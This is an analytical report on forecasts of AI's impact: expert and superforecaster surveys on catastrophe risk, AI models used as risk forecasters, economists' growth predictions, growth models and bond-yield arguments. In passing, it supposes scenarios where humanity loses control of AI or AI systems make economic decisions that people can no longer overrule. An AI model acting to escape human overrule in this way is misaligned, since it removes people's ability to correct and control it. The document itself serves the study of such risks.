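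A high level on this scale can be good or bad. Level 10 is an event that "alters the fate of the planet", and both extinction and utopia would qualify. So might a world that AI had changed beyond recognition but whose inhabitants considered it neither wonderful nor terrible. The question is about AI's "net impact", which panellists could interpret differently. If AI did both enormous good and enormous harm, one panellist might subtract the harm from the good and choose a low level, while another might choose a high level because so much had changed.

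The answers still put some limits on the intermediate share. Levels 5 to 8 almost certainly describe intermediate futures, because few people would rank extinction or utopia alongside electricity. The experts assign those levels a combined probability of 65%. Level 9 is probably mostly intermediate too, since agriculture and the Industrial Revolution transformed human life without ending or perfecting it. Including level 9 raises the share to 89%. These limits apply only to 2040, and nobody will check the forecasts behind them, because the institute considers the question too subjective to resolve.

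In answer to a separate question, about 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. These are shares of people, so they don't show how much probability anyone gave to utopia.

The more detailed answers were mixed. Among experts, 73% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Someone could hold both opinions and reasonably describe AI's overall effect as "somewhat positive".

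### Harm by 2100

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 5% by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

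The 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. But the tournament's AI experts were a smaller group of mostly different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Forecasters of all outlooks argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The fivefold difference between the two scenarios may not be entirely due to speed. For example, rapid progress could be more likely if countries are racing each other, and the race could also be dangerous for reasons other than speed.

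The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. If AI progress is rapid, the experts' median is 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the typical expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. Since the risk from AI in that case is 2%, the total would be about 7%, again leaving about 5 points for other causes. These subtractions are rough because the figures are medians, but they suggest that experts expect rapid AI progress to add risk from AI without greatly changing the risk from other causes. Some panellists would reject the distinction, arguing that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

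Most of the panel thinks a much smaller disaster is likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An event that killed 50 people would meet this threshold, so a world could pass it several times and still be well within the intermediate category.

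The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey used a much broader definition of catastrophe than LEAP, whose estimate was 5% by 2100. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the MIT definition as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million people are about 0.01% of humanity, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is roughly 800 times as high. Most of the MIT panel's catastrophes would happen in worlds that this report counts as intermediate.

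### What the worlds in between might be like

LEAP's other forecasts suggest what life might be like if AI neither kills a large share of people nor brings utopia. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five will be. Panellists who gave higher numbers cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

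Forecasters also expect losses from cybercrime to grow. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Deepfakes and personalised scams would account for much of the loss.

Experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't meet the survey question's criteria, because Anthropic had already released the models.

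The panel turned to benefits in its tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. This appears to be the latest wave that the Forecasting Research Institute had published by early December. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the experts' median forecasts for three measures of health and happiness.

| | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
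|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| World average life satisfaction in 2040, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 5.44 | About 5.5 to 5.6 | About 5.5 to 5.6 |

The last row gives the range for most groups of forecasters and scenarios, and no group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario.

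Even with rapid AI progress, the typical expert expects American life expectancy to improve at a fairly ordinary pace. It rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the same length of time, from 2023 to 2100, the typical expert expects it to rise by 16 years in the rapid scenario and by only six in the slow one, which is less than half the recent pace.

Forecasts of economic growth follow a similar pattern. The median forecast is that rich countries will grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently. Several panellists doubted the gains would reach everyone. They expected longer lives mainly for the well-off, and some thought robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off the path by which poorer ones have developed.

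The life-satisfaction forecasts are the closest LEAP comes to asking about human flourishing. Taken at face value, they suggest that even rapid progress would leave the world well short of utopia in 2040. Forecasters noted that average life satisfaction worldwide had hardly changed during the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

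But a measure that barely registers such events might also miss a large improvement, because people may compare their lives with their neighbours' or get used to new comforts and raise their standards. If progress is rapid, the panel's experts expect almost no change in how people rate their lives, even though they expect that the average American chatbot user in 2030 would want $1,500 to give up AI for a month.

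Together, the forecasts for rapid progress describe a world with long lives, fewer deaths from infectious disease, more fraud and a significant risk of dictatorship. Most scenario writers leave out mixed worlds like this. However, each figure is a separate median, so possibly no single panellist expects this combination. The medians would also hardly change if a tenth of the panel were certain of utopia, so readers can't infer from them how much probability the experts give to utopian futures.

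### Four AI models as forecasters

A monthly survey can include only a few questions because respondents get tired. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard where AI models make the forecasts. The institute selects the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

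According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every week each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources that mattered most. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' answers, which is the average of the middle two.

On 10 September 2026, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, compared with 5% for LEAP's experts. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 19% and 10%. The two groups used almost identical definitions of catastrophe, so wording probably explains little of the gap. The models may be forecasting faster progress, since their 12.3% is close to the 10% that experts give if progress is rapid. The models also made their forecasts about three months after the experts did.

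The models' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two answers, and neither is above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 was well below them and slightly below LEAP's experts, whose median for the same date was 2%. Replacing one or two of the models could change the headline figure a good deal even if nothing in the world had changed.

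The institute also tests how the models' forecasts depend on the pace of progress. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will reach on the capabilities index in six months' time, then forecasts the risks again assuming a high score. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of the models' own predictions, their forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Like the human panel, the models forecast greater danger if progress is faster.

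AIRO includes a question on whether AI will disempower humanity, an outcome that a threshold based on deaths can miss. But it tracks only risks, so it doesn't divide the remaining 87.7% between intermediate and utopian futures.

### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election a few months away. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin small enough to be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had won by about 20 points.

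Forecasts for 2100 are harder to test. AIRO includes forecasts for the next 12 months, but the models put the chance of an AI catastrophe in that time at 0.01%. If the year passes without one, a forecaster who said 1% will look almost as accurate, despite giving an estimate 100 times higher. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent incidents would be a better test, but a model could predict those well and still be wrong about rare disasters.

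Conditional forecasts are a known weakness of AI models, which is a reason for caution about the factor of 1.42. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the models had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

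Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't show whether faster progress causes more danger, because something else could cause both. To test whether models can tell cause from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ, which they can't do in the real world.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In one of his examples, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Forecasters who underestimate how capable AI will become may also misjudge its dangers and benefits, since LEAP's experts expect both to be greater when progress is rapid.

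A more basic objection is that forecasters have no relevant history to learn from. They usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events that shows how often something happens. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for this method to work. Past accidents that killed many people, for example, reveal little about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent system. The argument applies to both human forecasters and AI models. It means that success in forecasting elections and economic data is weak evidence for the 12.3% figure, though it doesn't show that the figure is too high or too low.

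The models may also be repeating human opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers' median answer to the same question was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

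Kauk thinks the models probably did not reach their answers independently, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and their developers' efforts to shape their behaviour may have pushed them in the same direction. That would make their close agreement less impressive. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their best estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

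AIRO's models can search the web, so they may find published forecasts, including LEAP's, as well as new evidence. Their 12.3% is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, though this may be a coincidence. Readers who treat the dashboard as independent of the experts' forecasts could be counting some of the same opinions twice.

Copying can't fully explain Kauk's results. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect a better grasp of what AI can do, or just more training text by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether its answers change.

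## How economists weigh modest against explosive growth

Economic growth is one of the few effects of AI that governments already measure, so growth forecasts show fairly precisely how much change people expect. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause explosive growth, meaning roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. Economists mostly expect far less, even if AI becomes extremely capable.

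For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Respondents each spent about eight hours on the survey. They forecast the American economy around 2030 and 2050, with no assumption about AI and also under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that LEAP uses.

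The survey avoided the main flaw in LEAP's question about those scenarios by asking for the probability that each would be the panel's most popular choice at the end of 2030, not the share of the vote it would receive. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Respondents could see the average answers from LEAP's 2025 survey, which may have influenced them, although the economists were more sceptical of rapid progress than LEAP's experts.

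### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives each group's median forecast for yearly growth between 2045 and 2050 in American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

| | No assumption about AI | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

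The American economy grew about 2.4% a year in the five years before the survey. The economists forecast nearly the same rate, 2.5%, for 2025 to 2030, and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Small differences in growth add up over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under the economists' main forecast. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% a year, in 20 years at 3.5%, and in less than three years at 30%.

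Even the 2.5% forecast is higher than most others. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers used for comparison put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9% to 2.1%. The rapid-progress figure of 3.5% is unusual, but the economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

The economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns things.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent level | 2050 | 2050 if progress is rapid |
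|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Unemployment counts only those who are looking, so it can stay low while millions of people stop looking for work. Part of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared the 55% forecast for rapid progress with the 59.2% forecast for slow progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million out of about 270 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that worlds with rapid progress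 may differ from slower ones in other ways, so AI might not cause the whole difference.

Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. The researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight, which lowered the economists' forecast for growth in 2050 under the rapid-progress scenario from 4% to 3.5%. Weighting can correct for age and region, but not for differences in outlook between people who answer an eight-hour survey and people who don't.

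### Why such capable AI adds so little growth

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and both scenarios describe AI that can do a great deal of paid work. Yet their growth forecast is barely above the recent rate. The explanation isn't that they forgot to take the scenarios into account. Weighting their three growth forecasts for 2050 by their average probabilities gives nearly the same answer as their main forecast:

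0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would increase expected growth only to about 3%. So the puzzle is why economists expect just 3.5% growth from AI that can outperform any freelance programmer and run robots in any home.

In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow diffusion, meaning that people and firms take time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. One economist noted that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others compared AI with cars and personal computers, which also took decades to raise productivity. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so they are compatible with slow diffusion.

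The second common argument was that bottlenecks would limit growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that economists cited limited supplies of energy and chips and the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to hold growth back. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

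Official statistics may also miss some of AI's benefits. GDP mostly counts things people pay for, so it leaves out much of the value of a free chatbot. And when firms retrain staff and redesign their work around AI, national accounts don't treat the results as an investment. Measured productivity can then look poor for years before it improves.

The survey didn't ask about growth between 2030 and 2045, so a modest forecast for the late 2040s doesn't rule out an earlier boom. One economist thought AI would add most to growth while firms were adopting it, and less once they had finished. If adoption peaked in the 2030s, growth could be very fast for a decade and ordinary again by 2045. The estimate that the economy would be 25% larger assumes growth changes smoothly from 2030 to 2045, so it would leave out such a boom.

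### What the economists disagree about

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts, including one from Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion.

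They pooled the economists' forecasts, measured the variance (how widely the possible outcomes are spread), and divided it into four parts. These are the results for growth from 2025 to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
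| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. A small part comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about AI's effects. The results for 2050 are similar.

Economists disagreed about the pace of progress. A quarter gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement looks unimportant mainly because most of them think AI's effect on growth is small. They expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so increasing its probability from 7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by little more than 0.1 points.

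The method also makes disagreement about capabilities look smaller than it is. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. A bigger problem is that all three scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists could agree on how capable AI will be that year, while one expects progress to stop there and the other expects superhuman AI by 2035. The calculation would treat their different growth forecasts for 2050 as a dispute about economics, when they disagree about AI. The researchers acknowledge that people may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect because most of the written explanations assumed similar capabilities.

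The conclusion is therefore fairly convincing for 2030 and much weaker for 2050. LEAP provides some further support for the 2030 result. Its economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. They gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their growth forecasts were about the same.

### The chance of very high growth

A median of 3.5% could still leave a substantial chance of much faster growth. To estimate that chance, the researchers converted each person's low, middle and high forecasts into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions. The table shows the resulting chance that growth will exceed 10% a year between 2045 and 2050.

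| | No assumption about AI | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |

The AI experts' figure may be too low. A quarter of them gave a median forecast of at least 10% growth under rapid progress, so they saw at least an even chance of growth that high. Their forecasts alone should add about 12.5 percentage points to the group's average probability. The researchers limited the influence of extreme forecasts when pooling them, which may account for some of the gap.

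LEAP's survey of June and July 2026 produced a similar result for a larger group of countries. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave advanced economies a one-in-ten chance of growing by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. For developing countries, the median forecast in that scenario was close to 6%. They grew almost that fast in the 2000s, so the forecast implies that even rapid AI progress would do little more than return them to their earlier rate.

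Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary for a rich country and would double its economy in about seven years, but the usual threshold for explosive growth is 30%. Neither survey shows how much probability people gave to 30% growth, though it must be less than they gave to 10%. Karger and colleagues note that no group's forecast came anywhere near 30%, even for rapid AI progress.

### Whether the forecasts are too low

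Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters who took part, was shocked by the results. The blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) argues that many of the forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. Bayesian Investor no longer had a record of the original answers, but had answered equivalent questions for LEAP in February 2026, giving rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. In those answers, the middle forecast for American growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below 11%.

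The argument for explosive growth starts from labour. Countries with growing populations produce more, and AI that can do human work is like a very fast-growing population. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could build robots, and manufacturing can expand by much more than 20% a year. Slow adoption would matter less because AI could start new companies, staffed mostly by AI, instead of waiting for older firms to reorganise.

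Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents imagined AI improving rapidly until 2030 and then stopping, which spared them from making strange forecasts for 2050. Respondents may also have relied too heavily on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

The sample may also have favoured cautious people. The researchers listed about 2,200 names from AI companies, before removing duplicates, and 30 of those people took part. Employees who expected AI to have the least effect may have been the most willing to take time off work for a long survey. But this can't explain the economists' forecasts, and it is hard to tell whether the people who declined would have given higher numbers.

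The economists' best reply is that firms may not automate a task even when they can. A hospital needs approval, insurance and patients' trust before it can replace a nurse with a machine. The scenarios also allow AI to cost as much as the professional it matches, in which case a firm gains little by switching. Even if AI makes some work almost free, the economy may still grow slowly if people spend most of their money on things AI can't provide. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected 57% of the labour force to have care and service jobs by 2050, up from 46% in 2025, which suggests they expect this work to remain largely human.

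These replies are much more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. In twenty years, countries can build many power plants and new firms can displace old ones. Ageing and low immigration reduce growth by leaving employers short of workers, which should matter far less once machines can do most jobs. The scenario's robots can already work in any home in 2030, so economists who expect humans to keep providing care for another twenty years must be relying on people's preferences, regulation or cost. Any of these could slow automation, but it isn't obvious that together they would hold growth to 3.5%.

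Forecasts of explosive growth are also open to doubt, because no rich country has sustained growth above 10%, and reaching 32% would require overcoming nearly every constraint. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth usually accelerates sharply even with strict bottlenecks, but it calls the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to be right. A central forecast of 3.5% for 2050 seems too low if AI becomes as capable as the rapid scenario describes and keeps improving, and a 5% chance of growth above 10% also seems too low, but it doesn't follow that 30% growth is the most likely result.

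Growth up to 2030 may not settle the argument. Bayesian Investor expects AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious only around the start of that year, so ordinary growth until then could be consistent with both views.

### Modest growth in good and bad futures

GDP can grow at 2.5% a year in very different worlds, so a forecast of that rate is not necessarily a forecast of an intermediate future. The economy might grow that fast under a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, or in a world where AI systems made all the important economic decisions and people could no longer overrule them. Even a catastrophe in the 2030s might not show in the growth rate for 2045 to 2050, because countries often grow quickly while they rebuild.

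Some respondents made ordinary central growth forecasts while worrying about extinction. Respondents were to enter growth of −100% if human economic activity ended. One economist forecast 3.5% growth to 2030 but entered −100% as the low forecast for 2050, because they put the risk of a catastrophic outcome by then at 10% or more. A superforecaster who expected 3.84% growth to 2030 put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI is developed. Leaving out these two respondents' stated risks would barely change the medians.

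In the forecasts for rapid progress, most of the gains also go to a minority. The economy would more than double between 2025 and 2050, while the median household's income would be only about 24% higher than in 2023. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists but a lower median income of $95,000. These figures are separate medians, and population growth explains some of the gap between economic growth and income growth, but they suggest that a typical family could see little of the new wealth.

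People who expected more growth also expected fewer people to work. Among economists who forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% among the rest. The figures for superforecasters were 30% and 59%. Whether lower participation is good or bad depends on how the people who don't work live. One respondent imagined a society so rich that many would choose leisure, while others expected workers to give up on work because their skills had become worthless.

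Government policy would largely decide which of these happens, and economists and the public want different policies. About 72% of the economists supported retraining for displaced workers, and 37% supported a universal basic income. Only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI progress were rapid, which is when workers would need the most help.

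Growth forecasts are a little more informative about the chance of a utopian future. One economist used growth of 20% a year to represent "material utopia for all". If utopia required even half that rate in the late 2040s, its chance would be less than 1% according to the economists' combined forecasts. But the fast growth could come earlier, and people could become much healthier, freer and safer without especially fast growth.

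## What growth models and asset prices imply

Economists' growth forecasts in surveys are judgements, whereas growth models and bond prices provide evidence without requiring anyone to name a probability. A growth model shows what would have to be true for AI to cause explosive growth. Bond prices reflect the expectations of investors with money at stake, along with other factors.

### Why growth explodes when machines do everything

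In an ordinary economy, the number of workers limits growth. Economists often write output as Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A is the level of technology, K the stock of machines and buildings, and L the number of workers. If a country doubles its machines and buildings but not its workers, output rises by only about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26.

If AI can do every job, machines supply the labour as well, and doubling them doubles output. The equation becomes Y = A × K, where A is now the yearly output from each unit of machines. If people reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, then:

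growth = *s*A − *d*

Suppose *s* is 25% and *d* is 5%. The economy grows by 5% a year if A is 0.4, by 15% if A is 0.8, and by 35% if A is 1.6, which is past the usual threshold for explosive growth.

With fixed technology, growth would be steady. Growth accelerates if AI also does the research that improves technology, because a richer economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make it grow faster still. In a simple version, every doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. If that rate starts at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. The doubling times add up to 50 years, at which point output in the model is infinite.

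Real output can't be infinite, so the result means that growth speeds up until something missing from the model, such as an energy shortage or a change in the law, stops it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) traces this kind of result to a 2018 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The result holds only under certain conditions. For example, growth doesn't explode if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

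### What happens if people must still do one task

The same 2018 paper stressed that a few tasks AI can't do might prevent the explosion. Imagine a health service with two tasks, diagnosing patients and nursing them. AI can diagnose, but only people can nurse. Let *a* be the amount of diagnosis and *h* the amount of nursing. The tasks are complementary, meaning that more of one is not much use without more of the other:

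output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*h*)

Both amounts start at 1, so output is 1. The table shows how output changes as AI increases the amount of diagnosis while nursing stays the same. For comparison, it includes a service where either task can fully replace the other, and one with ten complementary tasks, nine of which AI can do.

| Amount of each automated task | Two complementary tasks | Two interchangeable tasks | Ten complementary tasks, nine automated |
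|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 10 |

However good AI becomes at diagnosis, output in the first service can't more than double. Diagnosis also becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from 50% to 9% when the amount of diagnosis reaches 10, so further improvements matter less and less. Even if everyone who used to diagnose patients became a nurse, *h* would only double, raising the ceiling from 2 to 4.

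Output can still boom despite bottlenecks. If nine in ten tasks are automated, it can rise tenfold, which is growth of nearly 10% a year if spread over 25 years, or 26% a year over ten. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. It could therefore have a decade of nearly explosive growth and then settle down to 2% a year.

### Which assumption separates the models

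Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) has one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity, a total gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The estimate depends on the 4.6%, which Acemoglu based on early language models. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks at the same saving, the gain would be about 7%.

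In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) consider AI that can broadly replace human workers. They review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which AI automates research as well as production, but tasks are complementary. Growth accelerates in their model, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would otherwise be.

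Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer future growth from what technology companies are spending on AI. Their model implies that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total growth by 2030, and that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, with a large risk of a quite different outcome.

The main disagreement is over how much work only people will be able to do, and how essential that work will be to the economy. Acemoglu assumes that people will still do nearly all work for a decade. Jones and Tonetti assume that people will keep doing a shrinking but essential part of it, and Erdil and Besiroglu mostly consider what happens when people do hardly any. Explosive growth requires AI that can do almost everything, including physical work and research.

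None of these models can show how likely its own assumptions are to be right. Any probabilities in them are usually inputs. Wachter and Wachter, for example, assume a two-year period with a 50% chance each year of another jump in AI's importance, an assumption they chose to match the range of industry forecasts.

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) also uses an assumed risk to calculate how long a society should keep using a technology that brings both growth and danger. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The answer depends on θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when θ is 2.

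| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to stop using AI | After 40 years | After about 4.5 years |
| Consumption by then | 55 times higher | 57% higher |
| Chance of extinction along the way | 33% | 4% |

With the higher θ, the best plan leads to an intermediate future, because people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also reports that its results are extremely sensitive to people's risk aversion. But these calculations show what a society ought to do, and competing companies or countries might not stop after 4.5 years even if stopping would make them all better off.

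### The argument from interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. Their later paper defines the extremes as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Everything else is intermediate by that definition, including a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control over AI that leaves people alive.

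People save because they expect money to be useful later. Someone who expects to be vastly richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people thought either way, borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to attract savings. In a simple model, the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) is:

r = ρ + h + θg

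Here ρ is impatience, h the yearly chance of extinction, g the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ the same parameter as in Jones's model. With ρ and g both at 1%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues also found that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey data from 89 countries showed the same pattern. Some earlier studies found a weak or even negative link, but they mostly had to estimate inflation expectations from past inflation, which is less reliable than using bonds whose payments rise with prices. None of this evidence includes growth close to 30%, so applying it to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

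Real rates in rich countries have never been close to 31%. In August 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3%, near its highest in 18 years (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). Investors clearly aren't certain of an extreme future, but few people are, and mixed beliefs affect rates much less.

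Suppose that investors would accept 2% on a 30-year bond if they ruled out both extremes. Now suppose they give some probability *p* to an extreme future arriving by the time the bond pays out, and consider money worthless in that future. The bond is then worth only (1 − *p*) times as much to them, which raises its yield:

yield = 2% − ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30

| Chance of an extreme future within 30 years | 30-year real yield |
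|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 7.4% |

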